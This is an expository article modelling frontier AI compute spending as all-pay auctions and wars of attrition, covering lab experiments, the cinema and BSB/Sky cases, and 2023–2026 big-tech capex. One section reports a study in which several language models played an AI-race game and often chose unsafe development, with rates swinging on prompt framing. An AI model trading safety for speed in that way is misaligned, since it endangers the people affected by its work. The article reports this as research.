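# Frontier AI compute spending modelled as all-pay auctions and wars of attrition

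## All-pay auctions and wars of attrition: how the two models work

A frontier laboratory, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the most capable level. These companies need compute, which is the processing capacity of very large numbers of specialised chips, as well as buildings to house the chips and electricity to run them. Together with the technology groups that finance and host them, they spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on compute, buildings and electricity. Accountants book most of this as capital spending (capex), meaning money that buys lasting assets such as data centres and chips.

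In an ordinary auction, only the winner pays. A company that builds data centres in order to have the best model has paid for them even if it ends up with the second best. Its spending is a sunk cost to the extent that it cannot resell the assets, put them to another use or cancel the orders. This section explains how contestants can be expected to behave when losers also pay, how much they will spend in total, and how much of the prize's value will be left after that spending.

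Game theory has two standard models of this situation. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins, but every bidder pays its bid. In a war of attrition, each side pays for as long as it stays in, and the last to quit wins. Economists have applied the all-pay auction to lobbying, research races, political campaigns and competition for promotion. The war of attrition began in biology, as an account of how animals settle disputes without fighting. In both models, the prize, V, is the extra profit a contestant expects from winning rather than losing. Rent dissipation is the share of the prize that the contestants together spend trying to win it, where "rent" means profit above the normal return.

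### The all-pay auction between equals

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100 to each (in billions of dollars, say). Each chooses how much to spend without seeing the other's choice. The bigger spender wins the prize, but both lose the money they spent.

A company cannot sensibly settle on a single amount to spend. If one company were certain to spend 60, the other would spend slightly more and win, so the first would have done better to spend slightly more still, or nothing. But if the first spends nothing, its rival needs only a token bid to win, and the first would then gain by outbidding it. *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) gives the general proof that this cycle never ends. An equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no contestant gains by changing its own strategy alone, therefore has to involve mixed strategies,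 in which each company chooses its spending at random with fixed probabilities.

Which probabilities? A contestant will mix between two amounts only if both give it the same expected profit, since otherwise it would always pick the better one. Write F(x) for the chance that the rival spends no more than x. Spending x then brings in V with probability F(x) and costs x for certain, so the expected profit is

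F(x) × V − x.

A tiny bid costs next to nothing and almost never wins, so its expected profit is about zero. Every other amount in the mix must then have zero expected profit too, which means F(x) = x/V. This is the uniform distribution, so each company is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and V.

With V = 100, each of the two bidders spends 50 on average. Each wins half the time, so its expected winnings are also 50 and its expected profit is zero. Dissipation is complete because their combined spending averages 100, the full value of the prize.

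Results vary considerably around the averages. The winner bids about 67 on average and comes out about 33 ahead, while the loser bids about 33 and loses it all. In half of all such contests the two bids add up to more than the prize, so combined spending of 140 on a prize of 100 does not show that either bidder miscalculated.

The model requires only that rivals cannot predict how much a company will spend on a data centre, not that its board chooses the amount at random. Maynard Smith (1974) makes a similar point about animals in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*. A stable population may consist of individuals who each behave at random, or of individuals with different fixed habits in the right proportions. An opponent who does not know which individual it has met faces the same odds either way.

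Adding contestants changes individual bids but not the average total. Hillman and Samet show that n equal contestants each spend V/n on average, so the total is still V. As n rises, the distribution shifts towards small bids because each contestant has less chance of winning. There are also equilibria in which some contestants bid nothing. In *The all-pay auction with complete information*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) found a continuum of asymmetric equilibria that earlier work had missed. In all of them, equal contestants still spend a total of V on average and have an expected profit of zero.

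In Hillman and Samet's analysis, two things reduce spending below the value of the prize. The first is a large minimum stake required to take part, which means contestants sometimes stay out and occasionally nobody enters. The second is risk aversion, because a company that dislikes gambling spends less on a contest with only one winner.

### When one contestant is stronger

Now suppose the prize is worth 100 to the first company and 60 to the second. The second will never spend more than 60, so the first can guarantee a win by spending slightly more than that. This would leave it with about 40, so its expected gain in any equilibrium must be at least 40.

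The same reasoning about indifference settles the rest. Write v1 for the larger value and v2 for the smaller. The weaker company must expect zero from every amount it might spend, so the favourite's spending has to be uniform between 0 and v2, with an average of v2/2. The favourite must expect v1 − v2 from every amount it might spend, and this fixes the weaker company's behaviour: it stays out entirely with probability (v1 − v2)/v1, and otherwise it too spends something between 0 and v2, uniformly. Its average outlay is (v2/v1) × (v2/2). Adding the two averages gives total expected spending of

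(v2/2) × (1 + v2/v1).

If the prize is worth 100 to the favourite and 60 to the weaker company, the favourite spends 30 on average. The weaker company stays out 40% of the time and spends 18 on average, including the times it spends nothing, so total spending averages 48. The favourite wins 70% of the time, so its expected winnings are 70 and its expected profit is 40. The weaker company wins 30% of the time, so its expected winnings are 18, the same as its average spending.

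So a gap of 40 between the two valuations has cut total spending by more than half. The weaker side is discouraged from spending, which lets the favourite spend less too. The favourite still has to spend something, though, and the company that values the prize less wins three contests out of ten.

A difference in "value" can also represent a difference in ability. Baye and colleagues point out that a contestant with a higher cost per unit of effort behaves like one with a smaller prize. Suppose both companies stand to gain 100, but the second pays five dollars for computing capacity that the first gets for three. The numbers above apply again, with bids now measured in capacity. Total spending is 60, because the weaker company's 18 units cost it 30. A company that designs its own chips or borrows more cheaply is the favourite in this sense, even if winning is worth the same to both companies.

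When three or more companies all have different valuations, only the two with the highest valuations bid anything. Hillman and Riley (1989) introduced this result in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* and used it to explain why so few parties lobby for political favours, and why they spend so little compared with what the favours are worth. If several challengers tie for second place, more than one may bid, but Baye and colleagues show that total spending is then slightly lower. With valuations of 100, 50 and 50, total spending is 37.5 if one challenger stays out and about 36.2 if both challengers compete on the same terms.

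All of this assumes that the contestants know each other's valuations. *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction* (Krishna and Morgan, 1997) instead studies contestants who each have a private estimate of the prize's value. In the simplest case, two companies each have a value drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 100, and a company with value v spends v²/200, so one that values the prize at 80 spends 32. Total spending averages about 33 and the winner's value averages about 67, so the contestants together keep roughly half of that value. Complete dissipation depends on rivals knowing that they are evenly matched.

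### The war of attrition

Maynard Smith was interested in displays, contests in which two animals threaten each other without contact until one gives way. The animal that continues longer wins, regardless of which is stronger, and both use up time and energy while the display lasts.

Suppose two companies each pay c per year to stay in the contest. When one quits, the other collects V at once and stops paying. Neither can do well with a fixed quitting date. If both planned to leave after exactly three years, either would gain by staying a day longer. If both chose a very distant date, each would pay more than an even chance at the prize is worth and would do better to leave immediately.

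The equilibrium again makes each side indifferent, this time between quitting now and holding on a little longer. Let V be 100 and c be 10 per year. Staying for one more month costs about 0.83, and it pays off only if the rival happens to quit during that month, which would be worth 100. The two balance when the rival's chance of quitting in the month is about 0.83%, or 10% per year. In general the exit rate, the chance per unit of time that a contestant quits, is

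c/V.

Each company quits at a rate of 10% per year, so the combined rate is 20% per year and the first exit comes after five years on average. By then, each company has spent an average of 50, and together they have spent as much as the prize of 100 is worth. Each company's expected profit is zero, because it has an even chance of winning 100 and spends 50 on average. Expected profit is also zero in the all-pay auction between equals.

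Because the exit rate is constant, the expected time remaining does not depend on how long the contest has already lasted. If both companies are still in after five years, they can expect the contest to last another five years on average and to spend another 100 between them. The money they have already spent gives them no reason to stay or leave. Contests can therefore become very expensive. About one in seven lasts more than ten years, by which time each side has paid more than 100 and even the eventual winner has lost money. The winner of an all-pay auction with known values cannot lose money this way, because it never bids more than the prize is worth.

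The prize in both models is the difference between winning and losing. Maynard Smith used this point to explain why zero expected profit doesn't mean that animals burn all the energy in their food fighting over it and starve. A bird that loses a territory nests somewhere worse, so the prize is the difference in value between the two sites. The same applies to companies. If the leader in a market will earn 150 and the runner-up 50, the prize is 100. Two equal rivals can expect to spend 100 between them and end up with 50 each.

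Maynard Smith also asked whether a contestant should reveal how long it means to continue. If contestants can bluff without penalty, they should all announce "for ever", so nobody should believe the announcement. If announcements are truthful and binding, an opponent who hears a low figure can simply wait. Contestants should therefore look equally determined until the moment they quit. Maynard Smith cites Simpson's 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish, which fits this prediction fairly well. Bouts varied greatly in length, and the eventual winners and losers behaved much alike until near the end.

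A war of attrition does not always consume the whole prize, because the game has other equilibria. Suppose both sides can see some difference between them, such as which arrived first, and both expect the later arrival to give way. The later arrival then faces a rival prepared to spend more than the prize is worth, so it does best to leave at once, and nobody spends anything. Maynard Smith shows that such a convention can be stable even when the difference has no bearing on who would win a long contest. The same prize and costs can therefore lead to total waste or none, depending on what the rivals expect of each other. When the difference does matter, because one side has lower costs or more money, a separate theory covers which rival leaves first.

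### How the two models are related

The war of attrition can be treated as an all-pay auction in which the winner pays the loser's bid instead of its own. Each side's bid is the most it is prepared to pay before quitting. The loser pays its full bid, and the winner stops paying when the loser quits. Krishna and Morgan therefore describe the war of attrition as the second-price version of the all-pay auction, and the standard all-pay auction as the first-price version.

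This change of rule leads contestants to bid more. In a war of attrition with a prize of 100, each side bids an average of 100, twice the average bid in the all-pay auction. But both sides pay only the lower of the two bids, which averages 50, so together they again pay 100 on average.

This equality can break down when the contestants have private but related information. Krishna and Morgan consider bidders whose estimates of the prize tend to be high or low together, as they might be for laboratories that read the same evidence about how fast models improve with scale. If the link is not too strong, the war of attrition raises at least as much money as the all-pay auction, which raises at least as much as a sealed-bid auction where only the winner pays. In one of their examples, the war of attrition leaves bidders with an expected profit of zero. A bidder with a high estimate suspects that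 its rivals have high estimates too, so it expects to pay more, whether it loses and pays its own bid or wins and pays the loser's.

A war of attrition is nearly the opposite of a pre-emption game, though the two are easily confused. In a war of attrition, players use up resources for as long as they stay in, and the advantage goes to whoever stops last, so the danger is staying too long. In a pre-emption game, waiting is useful in itself but the advantage goes to whoever moves first, so the danger is moving too early. Two companies deciding when to release a product are in a pre-emption game if each extra month of testing improves the product but raises the risk that the rival releases first. A laboratory can be in both games at once, staying in the spending contest for years while hurrying each release.

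### When the biggest spender only probably wins

In both models, a company that spends one dollar more than its rivals wins the entire prize. Real contests are usually noisier. Economists describe the noise with a contest success function, a formula that converts each contestant's spending or speed into its chance of winning. In the best-known version, which the economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980, each contestant's chance equals its share of total spending, as in a raffle where spending buys tickets. A company that spends twice as much as its only rival therefore has a two-thirds chance of winning.

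Here a steady amount of spending is an equilibrium, and finding it takes one line of calculus. If the others spend Y in total, a company that spends x expects V × x/(x + Y) − x. Its best choice is where one more dollar adds exactly one dollar of expected prize, that is, where V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1. When all n contestants spend the same amount, Y is (n − 1) × x, and each spends V(n − 1)/n². Total spending is therefore

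V(n − 1)/n.

*The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, derives the same result as a special case of a more general formula. Two contestants now spend only half the value of the prize between them, so if the prize is worth 100, each expects a net gain of 25.

| Equal contestants, prize of 100 | Total spending in the lottery contest | Total spending in the all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
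| 2 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 67 | 100 |
| 5 | 80 | 100 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 |

The predicted effect of mergers on spending depends on the model, as the table shows. In the lottery, going from five contestants to two cuts spending from 80 to 50. In the all-pay auction between equals, the same change leaves spending unchanged. If the contestants in an all-pay auction are unequal, the effect depends on which one leaves. Suppose three companies value the prize at 100, 100 and 60. If the third leaves, spending stays at 100, because that company was not bidding. If one of the two leaders leaves, spending drops to 48.

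Tullock's formula also has a parameter, R, that connects the two columns. Each contestant's spending is raised to the power R before the shares are worked out, so a higher R makes a lead in spending more decisive. A contestant who spends twice as much as a rival wins two times out of three when R = 1 and four times out of five when R = 2. In *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) explain that in a two-player contest each player spends VR/4 as long as R is no more than 2. Together they spend half the prize at R = 1, three quarters at R = 1.5 and all of it at R = 2. The formula fails above R = 2 because it would have the players spend more than the prize between them, and a player who expected to lose money would bid zero instead. Some earlier writers mistakenly took such overspending seriously, but Baye and colleagues prove that average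 total spending never exceeds the prize in any equilibrium. As R grows without limit, the contest becomes the all-pay auction.

Which contest model fits compute spending depends largely on how decisive a lead in spending is. The all-pay column applies if twice the compute reliably gives the better model and the better model takes the market, but the lottery is a closer fit if luck, talent or a clever idea often beats a bigger budget.

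### What has to be true for the models to apply

The first requirement is that costs are sunk, and total capital spending doesn't show how much of the cost is. Suppose every company, win or lose, could recover half of what it spent, perhaps by renting its data centres to other users. Each dollar bid would then cost 50 cents, and two equal companies competing for a prize worth $100 would spend $200 between them and lose $100. Gross spending therefore overstates dissipation, especially when the assets are easy to reuse.

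Money that a company can't recover is not necessarily lost to society. Its payments to chip makers and builders are income for them, and a data centre built to win a race may also serve customers well. Baye and colleagues (1996) allow for this by treating only a fraction of the contestants' outlays as socially wasteful. Over-investment, meaning spending beyond the level that most benefits society as a whole, is therefore different from rent dissipation and has to be estimated separately.

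The prize must also depend on rank, with little left for the losers. V is small, however large the market is, if the second-best AI model earns almost as much as the best or if rivals can quickly copy the winner. The two contest models then predict modest spending on the contest itself. V is large if most customers switch to the leader, or if the leader can use its AI model to build the next one faster. Balance sheets don't show V, because it depends on the profits each company expects from winning and from losing, and only one of those outcomes will happen.

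Which model fits depends on when rivals commit their money. The all-pay auction fits rivals who commit once, without seeing what the others have committed. Companies that must order chips, land and power years ahead are roughly in this position. The war of attrition fits rivals who pay as they go, watch each other and can stop at any time, such as laboratories that raise new money each year to cover their losses. Both models apply to a company that buys computing capacity on five-year contracts. Each contract is a bid in an all-pay auction, and when it expires the company must decide whether to continue a war of attrition by signing another.

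## How people and firms have behaved in such contests

The equilibrium predictions assume that contestants judge the odds correctly and ignore money already spent. Economists have tested paid volunteers in such contests since the 1980s, and records from a few industries show how companies behaved in much the same position. Volunteers often spend more than the theory predicts when they must make a single, final bid, and somewhat less when they can watch the cost rise and choose when to stop. Cinema owners and satellite broadcasters kept competing for longer than was in their joint interest.

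### The dollar auction

Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, described an auction of a dollar bill in which the second-highest bidder also pays. Bids rise in steps of five cents, so at first a dollar seems to be on offer for a nickel. Suppose A has bid 95 cents and B has bid a dollar. If A stops now, A loses 95 cents. If A bids $1.05 and B stops, A loses only five cents. So A bids again, and B then faces the same choice with slightly more to lose. Each raise costs a bidder ten cents more for another chance at the dollar, and the rules set no limit on the bidding.

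Shubik's evidence that people overbid in the dollar auction was informal. *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (Conversable Economist, 2011) quotes him recommending that the game be played with a large crowd at a party, before the guests have started to calculate, and reporting that a dollar can sell for more than a dollar.

As in a war of attrition, a very high final price need not be a mistake. Suppose each side gives up one time in ten when it is behind, so that a ten-cent raise breaks even on average. The price then passes a dollar in about one auction in eight, but the auctioneer takes in slightly less than a dollar on average. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, proved that under Shubik's original rules no equilibrium brings in more than the value of the prize on average, contrary to his conjecture. They also found equilibria in which a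 third bidder repeatedly overtakes the top two and all three keep some of the gain.

O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, showed that two rational bidders can avoid the fight altogether if each knows how much the other has to spend. Suppose both have $2.50, and neither bids when bidding and stopping would leave them equally well off. A bid of $2.50 wins for certain, because the rival cannot top it. A player who has already bid $1.55 needs only 95 cents more to get there, which is worth paying for a dollar, so a rival who raises can expect an immediate jump to $2.50. The rival will therefore not top a bid of $1.55. By the same reasoning, a player who has already bid 60 cents would pay another 95 to reach $1.55, so the first bidder should open at 60 cents and the second should not bid.

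This solution is sensitive to the size of the players' budgets. If both players had $2.85, the right opening bid would be 95 cents, but if both had $2.90, it would be five cents. A small mistake about the other player's budget can start the bidding war that the calculation was meant to prevent. Leininger (1989) re-examined O'Neill's game in *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations* and found further bidding strategies. A company that can raise more money from investors partway through has no fixed budget, so a rival cannot reason backwards from one.

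### All-pay auctions in the laboratory

In a laboratory all-pay auction, participants bid without seeing anyone else's bid. Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006) ran ten rounds with groups of four, eight and twelve. Everyone in a group competed for the same known prize, so each group should have spent its value on average. The groups spent more, so bidders lost money on average.

Contestants usually overspent in the experiments reviewed in *A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2014). Overspending is best documented for lottery contests, where average spending across 30 experiments was 72% above the prediction, according to *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018). Two contestants who overspent by that much would together spend 86% of the prize's value instead of the predicted 50%, and four would spend more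 than the prize is worth.

Some people do this simply because they like winning. Sheremeta had participants compete first for money and then for no prize, and those who spent money when there was no prize had also bid more when there was one. Other experiments suggest that people also make mistakes, want to come out ahead of the others rather than earn the most, or act impulsively. Sheremeta measured impulsiveness with a short test of whether people check their first answer.

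Lugovskyy, Puzzello and Tucker (2010), in *An experimental investigation of overdissipation in the all pay auction*, found that participants overspent less as they repeated the auction, but still overspent. Bids matched the prediction only when the experimenters combined repetition with a change in how people took part.

Spending usually changes in the direction theory predicts, even though its level is usually different from the prediction. Sheremeta's review finds that people spend more when the prize is larger and less when luck plays a bigger part. Weaker contestants cut back against stronger ones, as the theory of unequal contests predicts. Müller and Schotter (2007) found an exaggerated form of this in groups of four, where people with high costs bid less than predicted, often next to nothing, and people with low costs bid more than predicted.

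### Wars of attrition in the laboratory

Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) expected to find overspending in the war of attrition too. For *Less fighting than expected*, they recruited 282 people at the University of Mannheim and paired them to compete for a prize of 100 points. In the main version, a clock ran and each player's cost grew every second until one of them pressed a button to stop, which gave the prize to the other. Players knew their own cost per second but only the range of their rival's, for instance 2.2 to 4.4 points. With that range, a player whose cost is 3.3 points per second should hold out for about 18 seconds, at a total cost of about 61 points. In an all-pay auction, the same player should bid only the equivalent of about 13 seconds.

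For comparison, some pairs set their maximum in advance and had the computer play out the war of attrition immediately, and others played an ordinary all-pay auction.

| Two bidders, prize of 100 | Bids compared with prediction | Total spending compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| War of attrition, running clock | 18% lower | 21% lower |
| War of attrition, limit fixed in advance | 8% lower (could be chance) | 11% lower |
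| All-pay auction | 13% higher (could be chance) | 4% lower (could be chance) |

People facing the clock gave up earlier than predicted, and they did not move closer to the prediction over the 24 rounds. Players who met a new opponent every round behaved the same way as those who kept one for six rounds, so tacit cooperation between familiar partners does not explain the early exits. Risk aversion may account for some of the gap, since Hörisch and Kirchkamp show that risk-averse players should quit sooner in a war of attrition.

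The contrast with the all-pay auction has at least two sources, one of which is the number of rivals. Hörisch and Kirchkamp list five earlier all-pay experiments, and the four that found overspending all used groups of four or more. The fifth used pairs and found no significant departure from equilibrium, and Hörisch and Kirchkamp found the same with their own pairs. Much of the apparent difference between the two games may therefore be due to group size.

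The rest seems to come from the game itself. Even among pairs, bids in the all-pay auction were clearly higher, relative to prediction, than bids against the clock. A sealed bid is a single decision made before any money is spent, whereas players facing the clock see their loss grow and can quit at any second. The visible clock may not explain the whole gap, because the difference between the clock version and the one with a limit fixed in advance is small enough to be chance. Shubik's party guests could also watch their losses grow, and they kept bidding. His evidence is anecdotal, however, and in his auction one more bid always seems to win back most of what a player is about to lose.

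The winner is easier to predict than the length of the contest. In Hörisch and Kirchkamp's experiment, players with lower costs held out longer, as theory predicts. Sheremeta cites Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2013) for the similar finding that the side with an advantage tends to win.

### Cinemas and satellite television

Declining industries offer a rare chance to observe companies quitting under nearly controlled conditions. American cinemas were losing their audience in the early 1950s, partly to television. In a town with more cinemas than its audience could support, each owner stood to gain if another closed first. Takahashi (2015), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, fitted a model of this contest to cinema closures between 1949 and 1955 and estimated that waiting for rivals to close delayed exit by 2.7 years on average.

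Ignorance of rivals' costs explained less than 4% of the delay in closing cinemas. Competition explained the rest, because owners deciding whether to close had no reason to consider the customers their rivals would gain. The estimate depends on a model, since nobody can observe when the same cinemas would have closed without rivals.

The fight over British satellite television was far more expensive, and the market was growing. British Satellite Broadcasting (BSB) held the official licence and bought its own satellites. Rupert Murdoch's Sky Television rented capacity on a Luxembourg satellite and went on air in February 1989, more than a year before BSB. The services needed different receiving equipment and few households would pay for both, so each company expected the leader to take most of the market. Both paid heavily for Hollywood films. By the autumn of 1990 Sky was losing about £2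 million a week and BSB several times as much. That November they merged into British Sky Broadcasting, nominally as equals, but Sky's managers ran the new company and it kept Sky's satellite system.

Each model describes part of this contest. BSB's satellites were a bid in an all-pay auction, since BSB had to pay for them before it had any viewers, while the weekly losses fit a war of attrition. The side with lower costs came out ahead. But neither model accounts for the merger that ended the contest. A merger stops the spending on both sides and leaves them the prize to share. Two equal rivals who expect to gain nothing by fighting should therefore prefer to merge on the first day, if they can agree on terms and the law allows it, but BSB and Sky fought for months before merging.

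### An AI race with a £2 prize

A company racing to develop a technology can compete too hard by taking risks to move faster, as well as by overspending. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied this with a game that 340 people recruited online completed in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also gave a higher payoff in that round, whatever the rival did.

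The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner who had played Unsafe might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

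Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 when the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, but only 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. At the higher risks both do far better by staying safe, but each is tempted to take a small risk, because one Unsafe round in nine wins the whole prize against a rival who always chooses Safe, at a risk of no more than 10%. As in an all-pay auction, the smallest lead wins everything, but here a loser's risky choices are not penalised, because only winners can suffer the setback.

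Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%, although the researchers had predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%. The 10% group is harder to compare with the others because the researchers added it later and 69% of its members were South African, against 23% in the 60% group. A player's general taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, did not predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

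The rival's behaviour mattered more. In an unplanned analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had done so in the previous round. In the planned statistical model, which allows each pair its own general level of risk-taking, the odds rose by about a third, and the result was on the edge of statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, but this result is barely statistically significant and loses significance when the analysis excludes first-round choices. After a round in which only the player in question had chosen Unsafe, the estimated association between being behind and choosing Unsafe is slightly negative.

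Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, Unsafe made up 17% of GPT-5-nano's choices, 22% of Claude Sonnet 5's, 33% of Claude Opus 5's and 54% of GPT-5.4-nano's, which was close to the 56% among humans. The Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People varied much more than any single model did. They sorted the games into eleven types by pattern of moves, and all eleven occurred among the human players, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

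Some of the models responded to risk much more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which gives the highest expected payoff for two players who can count on each other to act alike. But the models' behaviour depended heavily on their instructions. Telling a model that its executive was a risk-taker rather than cautious raised its Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also tested comprehension in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models' choices may therefore reflect the wording of the task as much as any strategy.

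### Stakes, repetition and management

The direction in which contestants respond is the safest finding to apply to AI companies. A bigger expected prize should increase spending, weak challengers should cut back early, and a laboratory that pays less for chips or financing should tend to outlast its rivals. The experiments give much less guidance on amounts, because the same kind of volunteer overspends in one contest format and underspends in another.

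The most obvious difference between these experiments and AI spending is the size of the stakes. When someone is playing for £2, the pleasure of winning can easily outweigh the money. That pleasure should matter less with billions at risk, although it may still influence a chief executive, who is mostly spending other people's money. Volunteers in most of these experiments also knew exactly what the prize was worth, whereas an AI company has to guess and can overspend through optimism alone.

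Volunteers in all-pay auction experiments learn to bid more carefully with repetition, and companies should too if they can learn in the same way. But an AI company has few chances to learn, because it may commit to a new generation of data centres only every year or two. It has also already made the next commitment by the time it knows whether the last one paid off.

Companies also have finance departments, boards and lenders, any of which can stop a contest that a lone player would continue. But BSB and Sky had professional managers and still made losses, and Takahashi estimates that cinemas waited years to close, a delay that can be explained without assuming anyone was irrational. A rational owner can stay open longer than is best for the industry because the benefit of leaving goes to someone else.

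## The capital spending of the largest technology companies, 2023 to 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $150 billion on data centres, chips and other lasting assets in 2023, and they plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. These four and Oracle are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and platform companies. Much of the spending is ordinary investment in capacity that customers are already renting. Part of it resembles a bid in an all-pay auction, and some investors and journalists describe the spending as a race that no company dares to leave.

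### Spending by company

| Capital spending, $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 48 | 78 | 128 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | about 170 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |

The figures up to 2025 come from the companies' own reports, with Microsoft's quarters regrouped into calendar years. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) collected the 2026 plans after the October results. The lower ends of the ranges come from S&P Global (2026) for Alphabet and *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) for Meta.

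None of the four companies reports its AI spending separately, and each defines capital spending a little differently. Amazon's $220 billion includes robots, semiconductors and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Alphabet's data centres also run Search and YouTube. Microsoft counts finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, while Meta counts the principal it repays on such leases (Meta, 2026).

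The increase in capital spending is a better guide to AI spending than the total. Amazon (2026) reports that its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion in a year, mainly because of AI. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) shows that Alphabet's spending has risen every quarter for over a year, from $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan.

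Oracle spent less, about $21 billion in the financial year to May 2025. SpaceX, which now owns the AI laboratory xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion in 2026. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, adds these two to the four companies in the table and finds that their combined quarterly spending has grown sevenfold since the end of 2022, to an annual rate of $1 trillion.

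### Cash, commitments and the October sell-off

Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion between July and September 2026, but its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Profit was higher because accountants spread the cost of a server over several years. Alphabet's depreciation charge for the quarter was $8.4 billion, while its capital spending was $51.4 billion. It raised $28.7 billion from new notes and $12.4 billion from new shares.

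Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September, and Meta's was minus $2.1 billion for the quarter. Quiroz-Gutierrez covers the four companies in the table and SpaceX. Of these five, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow that quarter.

Alphabet's quarterly filing also lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). These cover chips, servers and electricity, but also video rights. Alphabet has committed another $130.5 billion to data centre and energy leases that have not started yet, and $98.5 billion to guarantees on other companies' data centres and power equipment.

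Investors reacted badly to some of the October results. *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 13%, a loss of $500 billion in market value. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of a poor forecast from the chip maker Intel.

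Microsoft's shares rose after it reported capital spending of $45.2 billion for the quarter. It had forecast more than $50 billion, according to Bishop's *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (2026). Investors may have liked the lower figure, but they were also responding to faster-than-expected cloud growth. Microsoft had not decided to spend less. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that some outside computing capacity would arrive later than planned, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).

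If capital became more expensive for every contestant, the war of attrition model would predict earlier exits, because the exit rate, c/V, rises with the cost of staying in, c. The October results contain no sign of earlier exits yet. None of the four companies lowered its spending plan for 2026, Meta raised the bottom of its range, and Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

### The reasons that executives and investors give

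Executives mostly attribute the spending to customer demand. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October that customers were taking AI capacity almost as fast as the company could install it. Hood said demand for Microsoft's services still exceeded supply. Both have an interest in reassuring shareholders that the new data centres will pay for themselves.

On the same call, Jassy also cited rivalry, saying that Amazon had to invest to keep its lead, and called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity (鲍, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). In the third-quarter results from Meta (2026), Mark Zuckerberg describes the company's aim as "personal superintelligence for everyone".

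Two chief executives have said that spending too little is riskier than spending too much. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet told investors in July 2024 that the risk of under-investing was dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing, and that Alphabet could find other uses for any excess capacity. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in a September 2025 podcast interview that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk for Meta.

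This reasoning can be sound even for a company that doubts it will need the capacity. Suppose a data centre would earn an extra $100 billion if AI demand turns out high, and would lose $25 billion, after accounting for reuse, if demand turns out low. Building it is worthwhile if the chance of high demand is more than 20%, because at 20% the expected gain (0.2 × $100 billion) equals the expected loss (0.8 × $25 billion). But Pichai's remark does not show whether Alphabet is in a contest. A company can regret building too little because it had to turn customers away, which could also happen to a monopolist, or because a rival overtook it, and only the loss from being overtaken depends on rank.

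The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital makes the case for rivalry most directly in *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*. It argues that a company certain that AI would transform the economy, but with no competitors, would take its time, learn from its first data centres and avoid committing years of spending to designs that may soon be out of date. The hurry must therefore come from competition. In Sequoia's account, Microsoft and Amazon push each other to match every increase, and all the cloud companies are defending a business then worth $250 billion a year.

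The essay states an investor's position without testing it. Sequoia also has a stake in the outcome, since it backs start-ups and expects overbuilding to give them cheaper computing. The essay mixes several games. Rivals who watch and top each other's spending are in something like Shubik's dollar auction. Sequoia also warns that if a company waits, someone else will take the land and power, which describes a pre-emption game. Subhani calls the situation a game of chicken that nobody can quit.

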